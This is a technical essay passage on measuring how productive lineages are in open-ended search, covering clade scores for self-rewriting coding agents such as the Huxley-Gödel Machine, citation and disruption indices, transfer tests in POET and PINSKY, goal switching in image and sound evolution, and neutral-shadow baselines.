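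In the network that generates an image titled *Spotlight Casting Shadow*, Huizinga and colleagues found single connections that changed only the object, only its shadow or only the spotlight, and others that resized the object and shadow together. Biologists use the term canalization when some kinds of variation become easy to reach and others hard. The team also found some canalization in all 12 of the site's most-branched images. They did not label a matching group of rarely branched images, so this does not show that canalization made images successful.

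In an early image titled *Doorknob*, one connection in the network controlled the size and shape of a keyhole. Sixty-one generations later, the same connection controlled the size of the object in *Spotlight Casting Shadow*, and 35 generations after that, the shape of a standing man. *Doorknob*'s fitness counts only its direct descendants, so it leaves out these later uses.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

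A search can also use clade measures while it runs, to decide which artifact to build on next. The Darwin Gödel Machine favours coding agents that score well and have few children. SICA, another system in which coding agents rewrite themselves, always modifies the best scorer so far. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's score on coding tasks is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so their search judges an agent by its clade instead. The name refers to the biologist Julian Huxley, from whom they took the idea of the clade, and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only when it can prove the change will increase its expected reward.

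Their central quantity is clade-metaproductivity, or CMP. Let T be the current tree of agents, π the rules that the search follows, and U(a′) the true share of tasks that agent a′ can solve. If the search can recognise the best agent at the end, then

CMP(T, a) = E[max U(a′)]

where the maximum runs over all agents a′ in the clade of a when the budget runs out. This is the expected value of the best-descendant measure, except that the clade includes a itself. If A and B were already at the end of their run, A's value would be 60 and B's 75.

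Nobody can observe this expectation during a run, so the search estimates it from test results. Each test is one agent's attempt at one task, which it passes or fails. The estimate for an agent is the fraction of all tests in its clade so far that were passes. This is a clade mean with the root included, weighted by how often the search has tested each agent.

The formula computes an average, although the goal is a maximum. The search brings the average closer to the maximum by testing promising agents more often. If every agent in the example took 100 tests, the estimates would be 58.5% for A and 55.5% for B, so A would look better. If B and its three descendants instead took 10, 20, 50 and 120 tests, in order of descent, then at their true rates they would pass 4, 9, 31 and 90, for a total of 134 out of 200. B's estimate would rise to 67%, while A's could not exceed 60% under any allocation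 of tests.

At each step, the search decides whether to create an agent or test an existing one. It creates one if N^0.6 is at least the number of agents in the tree, where N is the number of tests so far. This permits about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. To choose the parent, the search draws a random number for every agent from a Beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, and modifies the agent with the highest draw. The curve for agent a is

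Beta(τ(1 + passes in the clade of a), τ(1 + failures in the clade of a))

More tests make the curve narrower. With τ at 1, the draws for B in the example would cluster closely around 67%. A new agent with one pass and one failure averages 50%, but its curve is so wide that about a quarter of its draws would be above 67%. This method, called Thompson sampling, selects each agent in proportion to how likely it is to be the best. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so the curves narrow and the search takes fewer risks as the budget runs out. The search chooses which agent to test next in the same way, but uses only each agent's own results.

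Pooling gives only limited help to an ancestor with a modest score. A clade's pass rate is a weighted average of the root's own rate and the rates of its children's clades, so if the root is below that average, at least one child's clade must be above it. In the example, the pooled rates rise along the chain from 67% for B to 68%, 71% and 75%. The estimate can rank B above agents on other branches, but the search will still tend to choose B's descendants before B. The estimate's main effects are probably to demote high scorers whose children do poorly and to add evidence about agents with few tests of their own.

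### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to exact CMP values could do what a Gödel machine does. The proof holds under these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance matters, with no reward along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or on what happened before.
- The total budget is finite and known, and every self-modification costs exactly one unit.
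- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- The Gödel machine knows the utility function completely.

Under these rules, the machine repeatedly chooses between a parent and its new child and can never go back to earlier agents. Every agent it can still reach is therefore in the clade of the one it picks, so that agent's CMP equals the value of picking it. Choosing the agent with the higher CMP is optimal, and the idealised machine would prove this and make that choice.

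The theorem concerns exact values, which are expectations over futures that the search has not yet run. It gives no guarantee for the pooled pass rate, and Wang and colleagues do not bound the difference between that rate and the exact value. The assumptions also leave out the feature that made Schmidhuber's machine hard to build, which is that its proofs take time it could otherwise use to earn reward.

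### Testing a clade score without leakage

Wang and colleagues tested whether the estimate predicts success by comparing it with the best pass rate among an agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. Because the clade's pooled results include the best descendant's tests, using them all would make the comparison circular. They therefore removed the agent's own tests from the prediction, along with the entire branch under whichever child led to the best descendant.

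For A, whose best child scores 59, the prediction would then come from the other two children and equal 57.5. B would have no prediction, because removing its only child's branch leaves no tests. The comparison can therefore include only agents with at least two children, and it measures whether an agent's other branches predict its best one. That is useful to know, but the comparison leaves out agents like B, which succeed through a single line of descendants.

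For the two older systems, the guidance score is an agent's own pass rate. In the weighted columns, agents count for more if their predictions are based on more tests. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in six languages, and the SWE-bench figures come from a subset of 60 tasks. The correlations with later success were as follows.

| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
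|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |

The clade estimate has the highest correlation in every column, but on SWE-bench its lead nearly disappears without the weights (0.512 against 0.444). The weights favour agents with large clades. Large clades are nested inside each other, so several of the most heavily weighted agents can share the same best descendant, and there are far fewer independent cases than agents. Each system's correlation also appears to be measured on the tree that system grew, so part of the difference may come from the trees. A stricter test would apply all three scores to the same finished trees, over several runs.

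The target is also noisy. Wang and colleagues noticed that many agents passed their first ten tasks and then did worse, because several tests run at once and easy tasks tend to finish first. They report that this bias had almost vanished after 50 tests, but an agent with fewer tests can still become a clade's "best descendant" through an inflated pass rate.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA each had 800 tests and started from an agent that solved 40% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50.0% for SICA, which ran into repeated errors partway through. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine was two tasks. The difference in computing time was larger, 517 processor-hours against 1,231, but some of the saving came from creating and testing agents in parallel. The comparison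 was between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the clade estimate contributed on its own.

### What later systems kept and changed

Several systems from 2026 build on the clade estimate or replace it. Lai and colleagues object that it gives all descendants equal weight, although remote ones may retain little of an ancestor's logic. They multiply the evidence from each descendant by 0.8 for every generation of distance. In the example with equal numbers of tests, this leaves A's clade mean almost unchanged at 58.6 and lowers B's from 55.5 to 52.2. The discount reduces the effect of remote failures on an ancestor's estimate, but it also reduces the effect of remote successes, which are the reason for looking at descendants.

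The evidence for the discount is thin. Lai and colleagues compared values of 0, 0.5 and 0.8 and found 0.8 best, but left out 1, the equal weighting they criticise. In a separate test over three runs, removing the discounting component made routes about 5% longer on one problem and changed another by 0.14%. Their published pseudocode also differs from their equations. It first adds every result in full to each ancestor and then sums over the clade again, which would give a grandchild more weight than a child.

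*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the clade-based choice of parents but changes how an agent edits itself. In the older systems, an agent sees the log of one failed task. In the new one, it may also see its own attempts at two tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. With 200 tests each, the new system beat the Huxley-Gödel Machine by 78.3% to 73.3% on SWE-bench and by 93.2% to 77.9% on Polyglot. The success of such a search therefore depends on more than choosing better parents.

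When an agent makes an edit by learning from another agent's attempt, Liu and colleagues record only the agent that made the edit as the child's parent. Without this kind of edit, the Polyglot result fell from 93.2% to 74.6%. The number of runs was limited, so the drop may not be typical. If it is, much of the system's progress depended on links that its clade scores ignore.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) drops clade scores. It criticises the Huxley-Gödel Machine for testing agents on randomly drawn tasks, since an agent that draws easy ones looks better than it is. Pooling a clade's results averages out some of this luck, but it helps least when the clade is small. The paper's system tests agents on a fixed set of tasks instead. While an agent waits for its tests, a language model compares its code with that of up to ten strong agents, and the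 search can build on the waiting agent straight away. On Polyglot the system reached 31.1% in 224 processor-hours, compared with 30.5% in 347 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. So a search can do about as well without descendant statistics, at least over 30 rounds of modification.

Clade scores are also harder to interpret when the standard of success changes during a run. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a search in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents, so that the system can work on tasks that have no fixed test, such as writing papers and proofs. The objective stays constant within a period and can change at the start of the next. A clade that spans several periods then contains scores from different standards, and averaging them would be like averaging marks from different exams. An analyst would have to rescore old agents or compare clades only within a period.

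Even with a constant standard, good descendants don't prove that the ancestor was good at producing them, because it may just have been a good starting point. To separate the two possibilities, Zhang and colleagues took agents selected by their growth score and transferred either the part that solves tasks or the part that writes modifications to a new domain, the grading of olympiad mathematics. Over 50 attempts, the modifying part alone produced a median gain of 0.62, and the task-solving part alone produced 0.10. But agents that the same score selected from runs of a hand-adapted version of the Darwin Gödel Machine produced almost no gain in the new domain.

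Such controlled comparisons are rare. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies of systems described as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed to have produced a better improver, only four compared earlier and later improvers from the same starting artifact with the same budget. Only 22% of the 90 independently evaluated the results of two or more reruns of the full process, so most claims about productive lineages rest on a single run.

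### Citations as descendant counts

Scientific papers have the longest record of this kind. If we treat a cited paper as the parent of the papers that cite it, its citation count is its number of direct children, and a typical paper has dozens of parents. Counting all descendants is of little use because, after a few generations, the descendants of almost any well-cited paper include a large part of its field. Most citation measures therefore stay close to the first generation.

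Raw citation counts are not comparable across fields, because some fields publish more papers with longer reference lists. The usual correction divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type. Suppose a mathematics paper has 12 citations where the average is 4, and a cell biology paper has 45 where the average is 30. Their normalised scores are 3 and 1.5, so the mathematics paper ranks higher. A few very highly cited papers can dominate these averages, so many analysts prefer percentile measures, such as whether a paper is among the top 10% of its field and year.

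Normalisation makes the average paper in every field worth exactly 1, so it cannot show whether a whole field has become more or less useful. Dividing each artifact's number of descendants by the average for its task would have the same limitation in an open-ended system. It would be fair to artifacts on unpopular tasks, but it would hide a move of the entire system towards tasks that nobody needs. Matching by year only compares papers of equal age and does not show whether early citations predict later ones.

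A second correction concerns the citing side. A paper with 10 references and a paper with 200 both give one citation to each work they list, so the second hands out twenty times as much credit. Fractional counting gives each reference 1/R of a citation, where R is the length of the list. A recursive version gives more weight to citations from papers that are themselves well cited:

vᵢ = (1 − q) + q Σ vₖ/Rₖ, summed over all papers k that cite i

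Here q is a number between 0 and 1. This is the PageRank formula, which Google's founders developed for web pages. It resembles reproductive value in a sexual species in that each paper passes a share of its value back to its parents, the credit shrinks with every step, and the parents receive equal shares whether or not they contributed equally.

Citations are an imprecise count of a paper's descendants. In *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* (1975), Moravcsik and Murugesan classified the references in 30 theoretical physics papers and judged about 40% of them perfunctory, meaning that they acknowledged related work that the paper did not really need. About one in seven disputed the cited work. Counting all of these as descendants overstates how much came of the cited paper. Citation counts can also understate it, because scientists stop citing results that have become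 common knowledge. A copying link in a self-modifying system is stronger evidence of descent than a citation, though the child may never use the part that made its parent distinctive.

### The disruption index

The disruption index uses the same links to ask whether a paper replaced its own ancestors. Funk and Owen-Smith introduced it for patents in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change* (2017), and others soon applied it to papers. It sorts later papers into three groups. Let f be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and r the number that cite only the references. Then

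D = (f − b)/(f + b + r)

The index, D, runs from −1 to 1. If 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 60 cite only its references, D is (30 − 10)/100, or 0.2. A high value suggests that people now build on this work without going back to what came before it, while a negative value suggests that the work consolidated an existing line of research.

Park, Leahey and Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023) and reported that scores had fallen steeply since the middle of the twentieth century. Holst and colleagues replied in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that the decline is largely due to papers whose references are missing from the database. No later paper can be recorded as citing both such a paper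 and its references, so it gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Missing references are more common for older papers. Park, Leahey and Funk have since reported that a decline remains when they exclude these papers.

Another criticism is that the growth of reference lists biases D. In *The Disruption Index Is Biased by Citation Inflation* (2024), Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli argue that longer lists make it more likely that a later paper cites both a work and its predecessors, which lowers D even if nothing about the work has changed. Oddly, when D is negative, additional papers that cite only the work's references, and not the work itself, raise the score towards zero and make the work look less consolidating.

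The index doesn't carry over directly to an archive that records one parent per artifact. A child in such an archive never lists its grandparent, so b is always zero and D can't be negative. D then reduces to the artifact's number of children divided by the total number of its children and siblings, which only measures popularity within the family. To show whether an artifact has displaced its ancestors, the archive would also need a log of reading links.

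## Counting transfers from one task to another

A child usually inherits its parent's task along with its design, so a long line of descendants may only mean that the system kept working on the same problem. A transfer is better evidence that a solution is widely useful, because the incoming solution has outscored one trained on the task, and the test used to compare them played little or no part in the incoming solution's development.

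POET has two family trees, one of courses and one of walkers. Each new course starts with a copy of its parent course's walker, so without transfer the two trees would have the same shape. A transfer moves a walker's lineage to another branch of the course tree, and an analyst could not detect this from the course tree alone.

### POET's transfer test

At regular intervals, POET takes each active course as a target and tries out the walkers from all the other courses on it. With 20 active courses, the procedure that Wang and colleagues describe has three steps:

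1. POET runs each of the 19 outside walkers on the target course with no further training. This is the direct test.
2. It copies each outside walker, trains the copy on the target course for one optimisation step and tests it again. In that step, the optimiser tries 512 random variations of the walker's network weights and shifts the weights towards the variations that scored well.
3. It takes the highest scorer among these 38 candidates and compares it with the incumbent, the target course's current walker. If the candidate scores higher, a copy of it replaces the incumbent, while the original stays on its own course.

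The second step gives a chance to walkers that are poorly suited to the new ground but adapt quickly. POET also runs the test whenever it creates a course, so a new course can start with a better walker than the one from its parent course.

Wang and colleagues count one replacement attempt each time a course goes through this test, no matter how many walkers take part. Their three main runs gave the following totals. The last column is the product of the two columns before it.

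| Run | Replacement attempts | Successful | Replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,894 | 53.62% | about 10,130 |
| 2 | 19,014 | 49.26% | about 9,370 |
| 3 | 18,798 | 48.89% | about 9,190 |

The success rate is about half, but up to 38 candidates compete for each place, so an individual candidate succeeds only about 1.3% of the time. Replacements were still frequent, averaging about one per course every 50 iterations over 25,200 iterations and 20 courses. Courses in the hardest class took about 2,200 iterations to solve on average, which is enough time for about 40 replacements, and it would be hard to say which of them mattered.

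### Runs without transfer

Wang and colleagues point out that transfer can be frequent without being essential, so they repeated the three runs with transfer disabled. These runs solved no extremely challenging courses, the class that combines wide gaps, high stumps and very rough ground. They also covered less of the space of possible courses. To measure coverage, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 random courses from each of three difficulty classes and found the distance from each to the nearest course that a run had created and solved. The distances were significantly smaller with transfer, but the p-value (below 10⁻¹⁵) overstates the certainty because it is based on the 3,000 sampled courses rather than on the runs, of which there were only three with transfer and three without.

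POET resets the optimiser whenever a new walker takes over a course, so the runs without transfer also lacked these resets. Each reset returns the size of the optimiser's random variations to 0.1. Otherwise the size shrinks by 0.1% per step until it reaches 0.01, after about 2,300 steps. In the runs without transfer, the search on each course narrowed as the course aged, while frequent replacements kept it wide in the ordinary runs. This may explain some of the difference in results. A control that reset the optimiser just as often, but left every walker in place, would separate the two effects.

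Even so, the control's total failure on the hardest class is good evidence that transfer as a whole matters in POET. It does not show which transfers matter, because the control blocked all of them at once.

### A skill that returned to flat ground

Wang and colleagues also followed one exchange in detail. The walker on a flat course had learned to shuffle forward without fully standing up, which was good enough there. At iteration 400, POET created a new course by adding small stumps to the flat one, and started it with a copy of the walker. The copy often stumbled, but over several hundred iterations of training it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps.

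At iteration 1,175, the upright walker won the transfer test on the original flat course and replaced the crouching one. It then developed a faster gait that used less energy, and scored 349 after 3,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues also trained the crouching walker on flat ground for 3,000 iterations with transfer turned off. Its gait hardly changed, and it scored 309.

This comparison is more informative than the thousands of replacements in the table because it includes what would have happened without the transfer. Lenski and colleagues made a similar comparison in Avida when they undid a harmful mutation to see whether EQU disappeared. The gain was modest, since a score of 230 already counts as solving a course, and Wang and colleagues presumably chose the case because it was striking. But it clearly shows a harder task producing a better solution to an easier one, which a curriculum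 that only moved walkers to harder courses would not have produced.

### False positives

Many of POET's replacements were probably not improvements. A walker's score fluctuates during training, and the original test compares the incumbent's single score with the best of up to 38 scores from other walkers. If all 20 walkers were equally good on a course and their scores differed only by independent noise, an outsider would have the highest score 38 times out of 39, or 97% of the time. POET would then record a successful transfer even though the new walker was no better than the incumbent.

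Real walkers differ greatly in ability. The later paper *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) tested 80 walkers on 80 courses and found none that could solve all or even most of them. This limits the number of serious rivals, but close relatives can still replace each other. Once a walker has moved from course A to course B, there are two nearly identical copies, and a small fluctuation could send the copy on B back to A. The log would then record two successful transfers even though no walker had gained a new skill.

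*Enhanced POET* introduced a stricter test. The threshold is now the highest of the incumbent's five most recent scores. An outside walker must first beat it in the direct test. If it does, POET trains a copy for one step, and the copy must beat the threshold too. The best copy that passes replaces the incumbent. Under the original rule, a walker could qualify by winning either with or without the extra step.

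The share of transfer attempts that succeeded fell from 50.44% to 22.31%. Wang and colleagues report that POET still created and solved equally diverse and difficult courses, using 79.7% of the original computation. The system therefore did as well without more than half of the original replacements. Some of the saving comes from skipping the training step for walkers that fail the direct test. A simpler rule that dropped the training step altogether performed poorly.

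The difference between the two rates does not measure the false positives. A stricter test also rejects some walkers that would have helped, such as one that scores badly at first but improves after a single step. Some walkers also still pass by luck. In the imaginary case of 20 equally good walkers, at least one of the 19 outsiders would pass both tests nearly 40% of the time. To count false positives directly, an analyst would have to retest each winner several times on the same course, along with the incumbent it displaced.

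### Transfers between similar and dissimilar tasks

Transfer is more surprising, and better evidence for the stepping-stone argument, when the two tasks have little in common. Wang and colleagues noticed in a family tree of courses that most successful transfers were between similar courses, though a few were between very different ones. Dharna, Hoover and colleagues examined this pattern more systematically in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022), using PINSKY, which adapts POET to simple video games.

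PINSKY generates levels for a game in which an agent has to pick up a key and carry it to a door (or to several doors, in half of the runs) while monsters chase it. It makes new levels by adding, removing and moving tiles, and keeps 30 active levels, each with its own agent. Six of the eight runs used a minimal criterion, which allowed a new level only if a planning program could beat it and an agent moving at random could not.

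After the runs, Dharna and colleagues sorted the levels into kinds. They described each level with six numbers: the counts of doors, monsters, interior walls and keys, and the lengths of the shortest paths from the start to the nearest key and from that key to the door or doors. They then compared levels by cosine similarity, which for these numbers runs from 0 to 1 and depends on their proportions. They went through the levels in turn and started a new kind whenever a level's similarity to every existing kind's representative was below 0.85. Finally, they assigned every level to the kind whose representative it most resembled.

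Most transfers stayed within one kind. In the first run with several doors, for example, 66% did, and 56% of all transfers were within a single dominant kind. But a large share of the levels that agents eventually solved had received a transfer from another kind. In the table, the default reward gives a point for each monster killed, for picking up the key and for opening a door. The aligned reward depends on reaching the goal quickly or, failing that, on surviving.

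| Run | Levels solved | Solved levels that involved transfer between kinds |
|---|---|---|
| One door, default reward | 62% | 74% |
| One door, aligned reward, first run | 90% | 39% |
| One door, aligned reward, second run | 83% | 41% |
| Several doors, default reward, first run | 13% | 75% |
| Several doors, default reward, second run | 8% | 49% |
| Several doors, aligned reward | 29% | 47% |
| One door, aligned reward, no minimal criterion | 61% | 41% |
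| Several doors, aligned reward, no minimal criterion | 10% | 31% |

The paper defines the last column inconsistently. The table gives the figures as the chance that a level was solved if it had received a transfer from another kind, while the text treats them as the share of solved levels that had received such a transfer. The text's reading seems to be right. In the first run with several doors, agents solved only 13% of the levels. Under the table's reading, 75% of the levels that received a transfer from another kind were solved, so at most 17% of all levels could have received one. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that 34% of transfers in that run crossed between kinds.

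The figures don't establish Dharna and colleagues' conclusion that transfer between kinds, though rarer, was crucial to the system's success. A level can receive several transfers before it is solved, and only one has to come from another kind for the level to count. If each transfer in the first run with several doors had an independent 34% chance of coming from another kind, a level that received three would have a 71% chance of getting at least one such transfer, and a level that received four would have an 81% chance. A figure of 75% is therefore about what one would expect even if transfers between kinds contributed nothing special. The paper gives no matching figure for unsolved levels, and nobody reran PINSKY with only the transfers between kinds blocked.

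The runs without the minimal criterion come closest to such a test. Nearly all of their levels belonged to one kind, transfers between kinds became rarer, and agents solved fewer levels. But there was only one such run for each type of level. Without the criterion, some levels may also have been impossible to solve, which alone would lower the share solved.

### How the definition of a kind changes the result

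The share of transfers that cross between kinds depends on the similarity threshold. It ranges from zero at a very low threshold, where all levels belong to one kind, to nearly all at a threshold near 1, where almost every level is its own kind. Dharna and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 0.99. At 0.6 or below they got about two kinds, which grouped levels that looked clearly different. At 0.90 or above the number of kinds doubled, and levels of different kinds no longer looked distinct. They left the threshold's effect on the transfer figures to future work.

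The paper singles out three transfers as crossings, between pairs of levels with similarities of 0.57, 0.71 and 0.73. If an analyst compared each pair directly, all three would count as crossings at a threshold of 0.85, but only one would at 0.6.

The measure itself also has limitations. Cosine similarity ignores overall size, so a level with exactly twice as much of everything as another has a similarity of 1 to it. Two levels also score 1 if they differ only in where a monster starts, although a monster next to the agent's starting point can make a level much harder. The result depends on the order in which the analyst goes through the levels, because the first level to fall outside the existing kinds becomes the representative of a new one.

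An analyst should at least report the share of crossings over the whole plausible range of thresholds. It may be better to drop the kinds and compare the similarity of task pairs in successful transfers with that of all the pairs the system tested. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) makes such a comparison for an algorithm that keeps a champion for each of many groups of objectives. With five objectives per group, two groups shared 1.87 objectives on average, compared with 1.90 to 1.92 when the offspring of one group's champion took over the other group. Similar groups exchanged solutions more often, but the difference was so slight that almost any group could supply a successor to any other.

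### When more transfer is worse

The PINSKY runs also show that a high transfer count is not a good sign in itself. Transfers were more common with the default reward than with the aligned one, yet agents solved fewer levels. With the default reward, an agent that kills two monsters outscores and replaces an agent that kills one, even if it is no closer to reaching the door. Further training then reinforces the killing. Machine-learning researchers call this negative transfer, and it would look like progress in a log that contains only scores.

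A low count is ambiguous too. If one agent became the best at everything, it would spread to all 30 levels in one round, and transfers would then stop because ties go to the incumbent. Transfers would also stop if every agent became so specialised in its own level that no agent from another level could beat it. Dharna and colleagues saw signs of specialisation, with transfers declining as levels became harder, but they had to look at the agents' abilities to tell which explanation fit.

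Another drawback of transfer is that each arrival replaces an incumbent that might have led to other solutions. *Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* tested a version in which offspring could not move to a new group of objectives, and this version produced fewer replacements but more unique solutions.

An agent that fails at its own task can still be useful on another. PINSKY made level 80 from level 75 by moving one monster into the agent's shortest path. The agent on level 80 never solved it while the level was active, so its score there would have marked it as a failure. But it did well enough on level 75 to replace the agent there, and level 75 was solved only after that transfer. Counting each level's descendants would miss this benefit, because it went from the child level back to its parent.

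### Goal switches in pictures and sounds

In some systems, one algorithm works on hundreds of tasks at once, and a new solution can replace the current one for any of them. *Innovation Engines* (2015), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, introduced a well-known example, an algorithm that evolves pictures using a neural network trained to recognise objects. For each class of object, the algorithm keeps a champion, the picture that the network most confidently assigns to that class. It makes a variant of a champion, scores the variant on every class and replaces any champion the variant beats. A *goal switch* occurs when the new champion of one class is a variant of another class's champion.

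A 2016 extended version of the paper reported that 17.9% of new champions arose through goal switches. *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to sounds, using a network that recognises 521 classes of sound. Over ten runs, each class had an average of 34.3 new champions, and 21.7 of these, or 63.2%, came from another class.

The rate of goal switching depends heavily on how each system is set up, so the higher rate for sounds doesn't show that sounds offer more stepping stones than pictures, or that the sound system exploits them better. In the sound study, a new sound took over every class in which it beat the champion, so one good sound could produce dozens of goal switches at once. The classes also overlap. Several are musical genres, and moving from pop music to rhythm and blues is a smaller step than moving from a banjo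 to an aircraft.

Jónsson and colleagues looked for larger steps by dividing the classes into musical and non-musical sounds, in a version of the system that also kept separate champions for five durations. They report that 20% of goal switches were between the two groups, but that figure is the number of switches between groups divided by the number within them (4.50 by 22.93). Switches between groups were 16% of all switches. Whether that is a lot depends on the sizes of the two groups. If they were equal, half of all switches would be between groups by chance.

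The same paper reports 29.1 goal switches per class for the version with five durations, and treats this as a significant increase over 21.7. However, its table lists 29.11 as the number of new champions and 24.61 as the number of goal switches. Goal switches would then make up about 85% of new champions, well above 63.2%, although the method of generating sounds was the same.

The best evidence that such counts are not comparable comes from another study by the same group. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues, 2025) replaced the named classes with a grid of 100 × 100 cells and varied how the search assigned sounds to cells. In two versions, principal component analysis derived the grid's two axes from measurements of the sounds. One version kept those axes throughout, and the other recalculated them periodically from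 the sounds found so far. In a third version, the experimenters picked two acoustic features by hand. Diversity is the average distance between the final sounds, and fitness is their similarity to a reference sound.

| Axes of the grid | Goal switches per cell | Diversity | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived from the sounds, then fixed | 7.3 | 0.512 | 0.570 |
| Derived from the sounds, recalculated periodically | 34.8 | 0.514 | 0.425 |
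| Chosen by hand | 7.8 | 0.148 | 0.662 |

Recalculating the axes produced almost five times as many goal switches, while diversity stayed the same and fitness fell. Jónsson and colleagues attribute part of the increase to the recalculation, which moves existing sounds into new cells, where they compete with different sounds. They suggest that this keeps the search from stagnating, and it may do so over longer runs. But it also means the count can rise without the search finding a new use for a sound. The two versions with fixed axes had nearly equal counts, even though one ended with more than three times the diversity of the other.

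Comparisons with POET are also difficult because the rates have different denominators. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang and colleagues describe their 22.31% as similar to the 17.9% from Innovation Engines and take this as a sign of healthy dynamics. Their figure is the share of transfer tests won by a walker from another course, while the Innovation Engines figure is the share of new champions that came from another task. Walkers in POET also train for 25 steps between tests. If each of those steps counted as a new champion from the walker's own course, walkers from other courses would account for less than 1% of new champions.

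A change in the rate can still be informative within one system if the tasks, the test and the counting rule stay the same.

### What to record about each transfer

A single transfer count mixes together how often the system tried a transfer, how often a solution from another task won, how long that win lasted and what it led to. Logging them separately is better.

For each attempt, including the failures, the log should contain the source task, the target task, the scores of both solutions and the number of candidates that competed. It should also record whether the solution from the source task had any training on the target task before the test. Without the failed attempts, an analyst can't tell whether solutions transfer more often between similar tasks because they fit better or because the system tests those transfers more often.

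For each acceptance, the system should save the displaced incumbent and record the margin of victory. It should then retest both solutions several times, since a lead that disappears on retesting was probably noise. Researchers can also keep training the saved incumbent with the same training budget to see whether it would have caught up, as Wang and colleagues did with the crouching walker. This takes too much compute for ten thousand replacements, but it is feasible for the few on which a conclusion depends.

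Persistence, the time until another outsider displaces the newcomer or the version of it that has since trained on the task, also needs a baseline. If outsiders win a fraction p of the tests, a solution lasts 1/p rounds on average, which is about two rounds under POET's original rule and four and a half under the stricter one. A transfer that lasts much longer than this is more likely to have brought a real improvement. The log should also record why each stay ended, because a walker can lose its place when POET retires its course, without being beaten by another walker.

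The analyst has to trace later descendants through the solutions, not the tasks. The upright walker's line runs from flat ground to stumps and back, while the course tree shows only a flat course with a stumpy child. For each accepted transfer, the analyst should count the tasks that the newcomer's descendants went on to solve, leaving out untrained copies that only hold a place on another task. A solution that holds a new task briefly can still contribute a lot. A walker might lose its new course after one round but in that time pass on what it learned there to a third course, and only the record of its descendants would show this.

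## Telling contribution apart from luck, exposure and replaceability

An artifact can have many descendants and still have made no difference. It may have gained them by luck or because the system displayed it prominently, or another artifact might have led to the same success. An ancestor's contribution is a difference between two probabilities:

contribution = P(success with the ancestor) − P(success without it)

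A single run gives only one outcome, with the ancestor present, so an analyst has to use simulation, randomisation or reruns to estimate how probable that outcome is with and without the ancestor.

### What chance alone produces

If each member of a new generation in a population of 100 copies a parent picked at random from the previous one, about 37 members of each generation leave no offspring and about two leave four or more, by chance alone. When the population's ancestry is traced backwards and k separate lines remain, the chance that two of them merge in a shared parent is roughly k(k − 1)/200 per generation, so the average wait for the next merger is about 200/(k(k − 1)) generations. The waits from k = 100 to k = 2 add up to 200 × (1 − 1/100), or about 198 generations. The whole population therefore descends from a single member that lived about 198 generations earlier on average and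 had no advantage over the other 99.

If an archive deletes nothing and each new artifact's parent is chosen at random from everything stored so far, the clade of the i-th artifact makes up 1/i of the archive on average, however large the archive grows. In a large archive, the tenth artifact's clade therefore has an expected share of 10%, but it has a 7.5% chance of exceeding 25% and an 8.6% chance of falling below 1%. A clade that fills a quarter of the archive is thus only modest evidence of the tenth artifact's merit, whereas the hundredth artifact's clade would almost never grow that large by chance.

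### Comparing a run with its neutral shadow

Few real systems are this simple, so researchers simulate a neutral version of the system. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, did this for Echo, John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate. They gave each genotype a counter that rose by one for every time step the genotype existed, and called the total its evolutionary activity.

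Bedau and colleagues paired each Echo run with a neutral shadow that had the same mutation rate. Whenever an agent was born or died in Echo, a randomly chosen member of the shadow population reproduced or died to match. A genotype could therefore last a long time in the shadow only by luck, and they subtracted the shadow's activity from Echo's.

When agents rarely interacted and needed few resources to stay alive, Echo's genotypes accumulated no more activity than the shadow's. When agents interacted often and needed more resources, the genotypes accumulated significantly more than the shadow's. With almost no mutation, a single genotype filled the population and its counter rose at every step. The same rise occurred in the shadow, so without the subtraction it could be mistaken for growing success.

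A shadow can take little computation to run. In *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics*, Standish took the changes in population size from each step of a model of competing species and assigned them in random order to the shadow's species. Activity values between 10 and 50 were about equally common with and without selection. Other studies of the same model had treated 10 as the threshold for a successful species, so they probably counted many species as successful that were only lucky.

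A shadow resembles the population it is meant to match less the longer it runs. Channon raised this objection in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, after runs of several million time steps with Geb, a world of up to 400 agents whose neural networks evolve. To limit this, Channon reset the shadow to the real population every 1,000 steps and compared the two one genetic rule at a time. A rule gained a point if it survived only in the real run and lost a point if it survived only in the shadow.

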